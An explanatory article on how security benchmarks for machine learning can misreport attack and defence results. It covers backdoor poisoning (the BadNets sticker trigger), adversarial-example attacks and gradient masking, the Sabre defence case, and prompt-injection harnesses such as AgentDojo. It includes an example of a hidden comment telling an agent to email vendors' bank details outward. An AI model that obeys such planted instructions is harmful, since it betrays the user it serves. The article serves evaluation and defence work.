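# Reproducibility practices for security benchmarks of machine learning

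## What a security benchmark measures and what its harness does

A security benchmark of machine learning is a standard set of attacks, models and test data that researchers use to measure how well a model withstands someone who wants it to misbehave. They run each attack against the model without a defence and again with one, then report how often the attack succeeded and how much the defence reduced the model's ordinary performance. The harness is the software that prepares the data and models, runs the attacks and defences, scores the outcomes and records the results. Papers that propose defences base much of their case on a low attack success rate, but a faulty harness can produce the same low rate.

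### A backdoored street-sign classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained one to sort US road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They then trained versions with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates.

In their threat model (the statement of who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want), a user hands the training of a network to an outside party, who is the attacker. The attacker may change the training data and settings at will but must return a network with the architecture the user ordered. The user tests it on private images and accepts it only if its accuracy is above some target. So the attacker needs the network to give accurate answers on ordinary images and wrong answers on images that carry the trigger.

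Gu and colleagues poisoned a network's training data. They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. The network's clean accuracy, which is its score on ordinary images, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a user would have little reason to reject it. It also read 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials that count as reaching the attacker's goal.

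A defence is any change to the data, the training, the finished model or its inputs that is meant to stop the attack. One common defence is fine-tuning, which trains the network a little further on a small set of trusted images in the hope of weakening the backdoor. If it works, the 90.3% drops towards zero and the 89.3% stays about the same. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. A defended network can avoid the label the attacker wanted and still be wrong, for example by labelling the stop sign as a warning sign.

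### The same parts in a tool-using agent

Language models that call tools, usually known as agents, face a different attack with the same structure. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read while working for someone else. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this in mock offices, banks, travel agencies and chat workspaces. A user task might be to pay a bill from a file, and the matching injection task to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker controls some of the data but neither the model nor the user's request.

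Agent benchmarks use similar measures. Benign utility corresponds to clean accuracy and is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an injection task. Fewer than 25% of the attacks succeeded against the best agents of 2024, and adding a separate detector of injected text lowered the rate to 8%.

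### One trial through the harness

The harness first loads the road-sign pictures, sets up the network and starts its random generators from a seed, the number that fixes the sequence they produce. To attack the network, it picks the pictures to poison, pastes the square on them, changes their labels and trains the network. To attack the agent, it fills the mock bank with dummy records and writes the injected instruction into a slot, such as the text of the bill. Then it applies the defence, by fine-tuning the network or by placing a detector between the tools and the agent.

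When the trial runs, the network receives a stop sign it has never seen, with a yellow square on it. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it gives a final answer. The scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether the trial succeeded, compares the network's label with the attacker's label. For the banking agent, it compares the accounts before and after the trial to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks like these over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

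Last, the harness combines many trials into one rate. With N trials and an observed success share p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), so 10 successes in 100 trials give a rate of 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The harness also needs a rule for trials that crash. If it counts them as failed attacks, a tool that crashes half the time will roughly halve the ASR. The final table won't show this, but readers can find it in the trace, the record of a single trial from input to verdict.

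### Why a low rate proves less than a high one

Herley (2016) wrote in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that in computer security "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". A system that nobody has broken may be secure, or it may have a weakness that nobody has found. Benchmarks usually support a narrower claim, that particular attacks fail against a particular system, and this can be observed. But a failed attack is still harder to interpret than a successful one. If an attack makes an agent send money to the wrong account, for example, anyone can see the transfer in the trace. If the attack fails, the defence may have stopped it, but it is also possible that the injected text never reached the agent, that the agent was too weak to carry out any transfer, or that the scorer checked the wrong account.

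Successes can be doubtful too. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on the test signs, the honest network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker makes a sign harder to read. The accuracy of a backdoored network trained to give random wrong labels fell to 1.3%. Cui, Yuan and colleagues point out in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* that a text classifier may change its answer because the trigger changed the meaning of the sentence, and that earlier work overestimated attacks by ignoring this. Still, someone can inspect the particular trial behind a doubtful success, while a doubtful zero puts the whole chain in question.

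### The premises of a defence claim

Suppose a paper reports that a defence brought the ASR down to 2% and concludes that the defence protects against the attack. The conclusion needs six premises:

1. The attack reached the system.
2. The attack succeeds when no defence is present.
3. The scorer recognises success and failure.
4. The defended system still does its ordinary work.
5. Nothing but the defence differs between the compared runs.
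6. The attack was strong enough for the claim.

Traces show whether premise 1 holds. An injection in an email that the agent never opens will fail every time. For each user task, AgentDojo stores a list of the tool calls that solve it, partly so that attackers can place their text where the agent will look.

The check for premise 2 is an undefended run, which repeats the same attack on the same system without the defence. This check takes little work and is important. Wu and colleagues found that several attacks, including the one from *BadNets*, failed to plant a backdoor in the EfficientNet-B3 network even without a defence, so any defence would have appeared highly effective there. A similar problem arises with agents. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they follow the injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection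 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's goals alone, as ordinary user requests, to show that an agent can achieve them.

Premise 3 calls for known-answer tests, in which the tester fixes the correct verdict in advance. For example, the tester can give the scorer one bank ledger that contains the attacker's transfer and one that does not, and check whether it tells them apart. An oracle defence tests more of the chain at once. It is given the true answer, such as the list of poisoned pictures, and removes every one before training. If the harness still reports a high ASR, the harness is the first place to look for a fault.

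A zero can mislead most easily on premise 4, because an attack also fails when the system does nothing. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that most either reduced utility considerably or were insecure. Sometimes the agent itself fails to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt gave an ASR of zero, but the traces often showed the agent putting off payments because the request was too vague. The experimenters then switched to a prompt that told the agent to act without asking for clarification.

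So every ASR needs a clean accuracy or a benign utility beside it. Folding the two into one score does not remove the need. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, the extended version of their paper, use a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a ten-class network has 90% clean accuracy and a 95% ASR, and a defence makes it give every picture the same harmless label. The ASR drops by 95 points and the accuracy by 80, to the 10% expected from a constant answer. This defence scores 0.575, which is higher than the score for leaving the network unchanged. A clean reference run, which repeats the recipe without the attack, is needed to measure how much accuracy the defence would remove from any model, poisoned or not.

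Fixed seeds and a manifest support premise 5. The manifest is a machine-written record of the command, full configuration, code version, data fingerprints, software and hardware used in a run. A reader can compare two manifests to see whether the defended run also had a newer model or a longer training schedule.

None of these practices establishes premise 6. An attack that works perfectly on an undefended system may still be weak against a defence, because nobody designed it to get past one. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, blocked all of a benchmark's ready-made injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues then let a second language model rewrite the injections over a few rounds, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded, and the ASR rose to 28.0%. With good records, though, a sceptic can rerun the same defence against a stronger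 attack.

### Why researchers began to share benchmarks

Until about 2020, most papers on poisoning tested their attacks in their own set-ups. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) examined how much the set-up mattered. They rebuilt the original tests of four attacks in one framework and obtained success rates of 92%, 88%, 86% and 69%. Then they changed one component at a time.

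The first two attacks slightly distort training pictures so that the network misclassifies one target picture. The original experiments used only networks trained with the Adam optimiser. With the more usual stochastic gradient descent and routine random flips and crops of the training pictures, the first attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and the second's from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target picture left to right cut the first attack's success rate to 7%. The original papers also reported few trials (30, 50 and in one case ten).

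Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test set-up. They proposed a common test with a shared limit on how far an attacker may distort a picture, 100 trials for most tests, and a seeded random choice of targets so that every attack faces the same ones. The attack that had reached 86% in its own setting succeeded only 1% of the time in the common test when networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A defence tested in that second setting would start from an ASR of 1%, so it would almost certainly appear to work.

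BackdoorBench made the same complaint in 2022 about defences as well as attacks, that authors compared new methods with few older ones, on few models, and under differing threat models. Wu and colleagues put eight attacks and nine defences into one codebase with one protocol from data preparation to scoring. They ran each attack against each defence and also with no defence, at five poisoning rates on four datasets and five network types, which makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 evaluations. By 2024 the codebase held 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to implement or reproduce, which is sensible for a benchmark but means that some strong attacks may be missing.

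### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable, valid

A shared harness lets many teams obtain the same number, but it doesn't ensure that the number is right, and the usual terms make the two easy to confuse. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) scheme for labeling papers whose code and data have been checked, calls a result repeatable if the researchers can reliably obtain it again themselves. A result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original researchers' materials, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it with materials built from scratch. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, as ACM did until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them.

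A result is valid if the number measures what it is reported to measure, and a repeatable, reproducible result can still be invalid. Suppose a scorer looks for the attacker's transfer under a mistyped account number. It returns an ASR of zero on every run, so the result is repeatable, and another team running the same code also gets zero, so the result is reproducible. The error would probably surface only when a third team wrote its own scorer. Real cases can be less obvious. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks shipped with a training schedule whose learning rate never decays, so anyone who ran those files as supplied would have reproduced the flaw along with the results. Even replication doesn't guarantee validity, because two teams can independently build the same weak attack and correctly agree that it fails.

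## How a broken attack can look like a working defence

Researchers who test defences for image classifiers have often traced a low attack success rate to a fault in the attack. Most of these cases concern adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a trained network mislabels them. This attack leaves the training data alone, unlike the backdoor in the road-sign network. The attacker starts with a picture whose correct label is known and looks for a nearby picture that the network gets wrong. "Nearby" usually means that no pixel may change by more than a budget, written ε. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see.

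Papers on defences against adversarial examples mostly report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. True robust accuracy depends on the worst alteration of each picture within the attack's budget, but nobody can search every alteration. If the attack finds no adversarial example for a picture when one exists, the picture counts as correctly classified, and the reported accuracy is higher than the true figure.

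### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied closely. It starts at the original picture, or at a random point near it, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the prediction of the network with weights θ moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. PGD keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can move to 102, 104 and so on, but never past 108.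 The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is good at finding adversarial inputs for ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

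A sound attack method can still fail because of how it is coded. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last picture of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the network and the last one did not. Searches can also stop too soon. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% against ten steps of PGD in its original evaluation, but 0% when Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps. Because papers often rely on unchecked attack code and unequal computing budgets, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, built AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under equal conditions.

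### Gradient masking and BPDA

Every step of PGD depends on the gradient, so a defence can make the attack fail by corrupting the gradient, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. If the gradient is zero at every pixel, PGD returns the picture it started with, even after 100 steps. If the gradient has the wrong sign, each step makes the network more certain of the correct label. The harness records a failed attack in both cases.

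Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and better attacks broke six completely and one partly. Some defences masked the gradient with operations such as rounding, which leave no gradient or an incorrect one. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, so an attacker could learn little about the next random draw from the gradient of the last. A third group used computations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew uncontrollably.

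Gradient masking can occur in a model that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary networks trained on voting data became so confident in their answers that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, and a different loss function restored it. Defensive distillation, an early defence, appeared to work for much the same reason. Its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when Pintor and colleagues computed the gradient from the network's raw scores instead of its final probabilities.

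Attackers have standard remedies. Against random defences they average the gradient over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For a component without a useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which substitutes an estimate. Take a defence that cleans a picture with a function g and then classifies it with a network f. The attack runs the real g forwards, so the network receives exactly what it would receive in use. On the way back, when the attack computes the gradient, it replaces g with a smooth stand-in. If cleaning changes the picture only a little, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

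∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

With BPDA, the attacker cleans the picture, takes the network's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the original. This works well against JPEG compression, for example. The researchers who proposed compression as a defence could not differentiate through it, so they attacked the bare network and tried the resulting pictures on the defended one. When Pintor and colleagues reran this kind of attack, robust accuracy was 74%. With BPDA and PGD, robust accuracy was 1% or less.

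But the stand-in is an approximation, and a poor one can also mask the gradient. Diffusion purifiers add noise to a picture and then remove it with an image-generating network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds the identity a poor approximation for these purifiers, because they change even clean pictures considerably, but a fairly good one for JPEG and simple blurring. For the purifier DiffPure on CIFAR-10, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports a robust accuracy of 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under an attack that uses the full gradient.

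Running PGD on the undefended network will not expose any of this, because the attack breaks only when someone adds the defence. PGD succeeds without the defence, so the second premise of the defence claim holds.

### The Sabre case

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. It filters an input to remove adversarial noise and passes the result to a network. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

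In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) started from two published results that no correct test could have produced. In the first, the Sabre defence's accuracy on Speech Commands, a set of audio recordings, was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under seven steps of PGD and 95.68% under twenty. An attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot be higher than accuracy without one. The second result was an accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture the same solid grey, which should reduce the network's accuracy to that of guessing.

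The cause was a single line in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA. The filter was differentiable and had a useful gradient, but BPDA discarded it and used the identity function's gradient instead. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell below 5% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% at the original budget.

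Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and changed the code. The second version rounded the pixels first, to 0 or 1 for MNIST and to one decimal place for CIFAR-10. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero, so they wrote a rounding function that was meant to have a useful one. Its graph is a rising staircase whose treads slope slightly downwards, so the gradient is negative almost everywhere, and PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. This time the attack did need BPDA, and Carlini added it around the rounding function. The attack then succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though against a network that Carlini had trained himself because Diallo and Patras had not provided theirs. On MNIST it succeeded 21% of the time, which is still worse for Sabre than the 13% reported in 2017 for rounding to 0 or 1 with no other defence. When Carlini rounded the MNIST pixels to one decimal place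 instead, the success rate rose to 100%.

In late May 2024 the authors released a third version, together with a trained CIFAR-10 network. One of the roughly 300 changed lines rounded the inputs to eight levels, with no attempt at smoothing. This made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the robust accuracy appeared to be 90%. When Carlini switched the line off to search for adversarial examples and back on to test them, the accuracy was 0%.

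The fourth version, released on June 4, had no rounding. When Carlini ran the paper's own PGD test on it, accuracy under attack rose to 100%, above the published 93%. He reasoned that if steps along the gradient raised accuracy, steps in the opposite direction should lower it, so he made the step size negative. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. He did not establish why the gradient pointed backwards.

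Sabre's developers answered the criticism of their published results in writing, and Carlini printed the answer in full. They said accuracy on the audio data was higher under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which showed that the clean recordings also contained noise. They accepted the theory about the budget of 0.5 but said it does not guarantee that any attack method would find the perturbations. They said they had used BPDA only to ensure differentiability, whatever the implementation details. They took "adaptive attack" to mean the most suitable existing attack for each sample, and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks and random noise to be outside their threat model, and objected to Carlini's use of GPT-4, which had picked out the two impossible results from screenshots before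 he checked them.

Their explanation of how the audio figures arose may well be right, but the figures still don't measure robustness, because a real attacker would not choose a perturbation that helps the classifier. In their answer on the budget of 0.5, they concede the main point, because if the perturbations exist and the attack missed them, then 92.66% reflects the attack's performance. On the threat model, Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. Their account of the rounding is harder to follow. They told him that it had always been part of the defence, and later that the version without it matched the original experiments. An exact record of the code would have settled the conflict.

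### Cheap warning signs

Anomalies like Sabre's were already known. Five years earlier, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had provided a checklist of common mistakes. Many of its checks compare two attacks, one of which has all the other's options and more. The attack with more options should do at least as well, and if it does worse, something is wrong with that attack.

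More steps should not make an attack less successful. PGD can take the same first step as FGSM and then continue, so if 100 steps of PGD find fewer adversarial examples than the single step of FGSM, the search is stuck or heading the wrong way. This also happened with Sabre. Its developers replied that standard implementations keep perturbing samples that the network already mislabels. This is plausible, but it describes the fault that Pintor and colleagues found in the attack libraries, where the search finds an adversarial example but continues past it and returns a sample that fails.

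Researchers also need to check whether the attack's search has finished. The checklist suggests doubling the number of steps on a few inputs to see whether the success rate changes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar check on two purifiers that protect agents reading web-shop pages. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart with a second method lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and by 15 for the other. The second purifier's original figure was therefore probably too high, although the check covered only 20 pages and the paper's bracketed range, if it is a 95% interval, is wide.

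 The range given for that drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points.

Random noise is another useful comparison, because it uses no information about the network. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of the permitted size on each picture. If noise finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradient is leading PGD away from them. Gradient-free attacks, which use only the network's outputs, allow a similar check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports testing one such attack, SPSA, on a range of classifiers. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type, where the result suggested masked gradients. This check is less informative for defences that use randomness, since gradient-free attacks also do badly against them. The checklist recommends fixing the random draw in these cases and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

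With an unlimited perturbation, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. An attack that still fails is faulty or stuck. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on ten pictures for each of six published defences, and some of the attacks failed for every defence. They took this as a reason to improve the attacks and did not count the defences as broken. Failures like these are evidence against the test, and the defence may still turn out to be good.

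Recent work has added more direct checks of the gradient. In *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defences that compress and reconstruct a picture, one control replaces a defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well with noise as with the computed gradient, so the computed gradient contained little useful information. *DRIFT* (2025) uses a finite-difference check: move the picture a small distance η in a random direction v, measure how much the loss really changes, and compare that with the change the gradient predicts:

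v · ∇ₓL ≈ ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

A large mismatch would reveal a bad BPDA stand-in like the one in Sabre's first version. But the sloping staircase in the second version could pass, because the function really does go down between jumps. A short step would therefore confirm the misleading gradient, and only a step long enough to cross a jump would show that the function rises. Combining several checks therefore makes sense. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent systems.

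Carlini and colleagues call their checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some ineffective defences would pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences did not pass them all.

### Planting an adversarial example

The signs above appear only when a fault visibly affects the results. The checklist also recommends trying a new attack on a model built to be insecure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a standard known-answer test for attacks, the binarization test, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The test alters the defended model to guarantee that an adversarial example exists, then measures how often the original attack finds one.

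For each test picture, the tester creates one set of noisy copies well inside the permitted budget and another exactly at its limit. The tester then removes the defended network's last layer, passes both sets through the remaining layers, and trains a new last layer to put the inner copies in class 0 and the outer copies in class 1. If the new layer cannot separate the two sets perfectly, the tester skips the picture. Otherwise, the original picture is in class 0, and every outer copy is an adversarial example within the budget. The other layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hinders the attack is still there.

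The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of 0.95. They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack had, because finding planted examples is little evidence that an attack works if random search finds them nearly as often. To set the difficulty, they advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that rate has failed the test.

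The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed. One was the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. It scored 0.04, meaning that the attack found an adversarial example for 4% of the pictures, although every picture had one. The evaluation code kept updating the stored averages that batch normalisation layers use to rescale values inside the network. Those averages should be frozen in a finished network, and updating them changed the model's behaviour while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. They report the two corrections together, so their results don't separate the effect of each.

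Another unbroken defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, but the original evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues exposed this with a second, inverted test, in which the attack must find a picture that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should score poorly on at least one of the two tests. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

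The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack code worked but was given the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the network had mislabelled a picture, the attack could correct the mistake. The altered model in the test classifies every original picture correctly, so the two labels never differ and the fault cannot appear. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time and the testers could not make the task harder. Four improved attacks also broke their defences despite scoring below 0.95, so a low score makes an attack's result uninformative only if the attack fails.

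In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later applied the binarization test to a new defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network, using noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions. The original attack passed the test on only 60% of the pictures, even though attacks on the defence produced patterns that looked like the target class, such as a cat, which many people take as a sign that the gradients are sound. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 test pictures from each of two datasets as Zhang and colleagues improved the attack. AutoAttack, used in the original evaluation, is a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning.

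| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without the masking component, with the results transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of their own report had a bug with the opposite effect, making the defence look weaker than it was. Each stage of their attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's authors, found the mistake. In the corrected version, the PGD attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original pictures and the original defence. Any harness could do the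 same with little extra work.

### Broken attacks and weak attacks

A broken attack doesn't do what its designer intended, for example because its code returns the wrong picture or follows a gradient that points backwards. A weak attack works as intended, but its designer had a different defence in mind or gave up early. Debugging fixes a broken attack, while a weak one calls for an adaptive attack, which is designed around the details of the particular defence.

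Warning signs and planted examples are good at exposing broken attacks and catch some weak ones, such as the attack that ignored a detector. Passing these checks does not show that a defence will hold against an attacker who adapts to it. The attack may find the planted examples easily and still miss the natural ones, which can be rarer or lie where its loss function never leads it. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can remove known faults but cannot show that a program has none.

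A sincere attempt to adapt an attack to a defence may still fall short. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences. Their designers had already tested almost all of them with attacks they called adaptive, but had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Several had chosen a loss function that was a poor measure of success, so even maximising it perfectly could have produced an image the network labelled correctly. Checking the gradient would not reveal this problem, because the gradient can be accurate for the wrong loss function. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the original ones, but they had to think carefully about which part of each defence mattered.

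They also concluded that nobody could automate this work, but language-model agents have since begun to do parts of it. In early 2025, the best agent in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) succeeded against only 21% of a set of real defences, and even those successes are not definitive breaks, because the benchmark may run some defences in simplified or poorly tuned versions. By 2026, agents were devising new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed existing ones, and *Claudini* (2026) proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. Such tests are needed because text-based defences that seemed robust to fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts. An attack on an agent can also fail for a simpler reason, which is that it never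 reaches the model.

Adversarial training is the main empirical defence to have survived this kind of scrutiny. It teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly by training on them. Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, published their code and invited others to attack their MNIST network. A year later, Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in the method and measured 47% on CIFAR-10. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean pictures and does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

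## How test harnesses for chatbots and agents miscount attacks

Attacks on language-model agents usually consist of ordinary text, so most of the gradient checks developed for image classifiers don't apply to them. The test harness may fail to insert the text, insert it where the agent never reads it, or misclassify what the agent does afterwards. The run still finishes without an error message and produces a believable attack success rate.

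### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Researchers call a prompt injection indirect when the attacker plants it in material that the agent will fetch. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to open a checklist of new vendors and confirm that each one is in the company database. A comment in the checklist, invisible to human readers, contains instructions to look up the vendors' bank details and email them to an outside address. The model receives the request and the comment as one stream of text, and nothing in its architecture separates instructions from data.

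AgentDojo, a benchmark of mock offices and banks, puts placeholders for attack text in emails, files and other places where untrusted text would naturally appear. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* calls these injection points. After each run, the harness checks the final state of the mock environment once for the user's task and once for the attacker's goal.

*SecOPD* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo 1.2.1, notes that utility under attack and attack success rate (ASR) are not mutually exclusive, so an agent that pays both the user's bill and the attacker can score on both. An agent can also complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. ASR counts this as a failed attack, just as it does when an agent ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.

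Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, and 560 of them belong to the workspace suite of email, calendar and file tasks. Ma and colleagues left that suite out of their tests because agents in preliminary runs completed neither task in 52.9% of its pairings. The average attack success rate over all 949 pairings can therefore be low partly because agents often fail at both tasks in the largest suite.

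### Four defects in one harness

Shaw audited an unnamed benchmark for indirect prompt injection by comparing its source code with its data. Each of the 43 attack scenarios had a free-text description of where to insert the payload (the attacker's planted text), but the harness inserted it only if the description matched one of four fixed strings. In 39 scenarios, the description matched none of them. The harness ran those scenarios anyway, gave no warning and counted each as an attack trial. In these trials the agents saw only the default contents of a shared environment, which included one crude payload, so the benchmark mostly tested that one attack repeatedly.

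The scorer had a different fault. It checked only the names of the tools an agent called. In the vendor example, the legitimate check and the theft both need the database tool, so an agent that ignored the hidden comment and looked up the vendors would count as hijacked. Shaw built a corrected harness, recorded 258 attack runs with it and scored the same traces in two ways. Scoring by tool name alone gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, while scoring by tool name and arguments (what the agent asked the tool to do) gave 1.2%, or three runs.

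Because the traces are identical, the gap comes entirely from the scorer. The gap's size depends on how often honest and hostile tasks share a tool, so it would differ elsewhere. It doesn't measure the error in the audited benchmark's published results, because the 258 runs came from Shaw's own harness. Running the old scorer on a single trace of an honest database lookup would have exposed the fault.

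The audited harness also counted failures against defences that had not caused them. All scenarios shared a handful of emails and files and one database table, so many ordinary tasks required files that did not exist. The harness recorded the resulting errors as false rejections, which are legitimate actions blocked by a defence. It also recorded false rejections when models could not produce a valid tool call. An earlier report had given Gemma 4 12B a false-rejection rate of 100% and described this as a barrier in the model. In Shaw's harness, the same model made valid tool calls on all ten simple tasks.

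One clue was that the audited harness reported many false rejections even with no defence installed, which is impossible. Shaw's version reduces this problem, but it still reports a false-rejection rate of 7.7% with no defence for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study. This is because it counts an ordinary task as falsely rejected whenever the agent did not call all the required tools. A defence is therefore responsible for at most the increase over that baseline. With a second model judging each tool call, the rate was 11.5%, an increase of two tasks out of 52. Shaw's utility score also checks only tool names, so an agent that calls the right tool with the wrong arguments gets full credit.

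Finally, the audited harness saved only overall percentages, with no record of the tool calls, their arguments, the defence's decisions or the agent's answers. Nobody could have found the other three defects from its reports. Even its significance tests used counts calculated back from rounded percentages.

### The model that fell from 62.8% to 0%

The audited harness had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded against it in Shaw's harness. A lack of capability does not explain the zero success rate, since the model opened the material containing the injection in 41 of the 43 scenarios, called the tools needed for the user's task in 72% of them, and passed all ten simple tool tasks.

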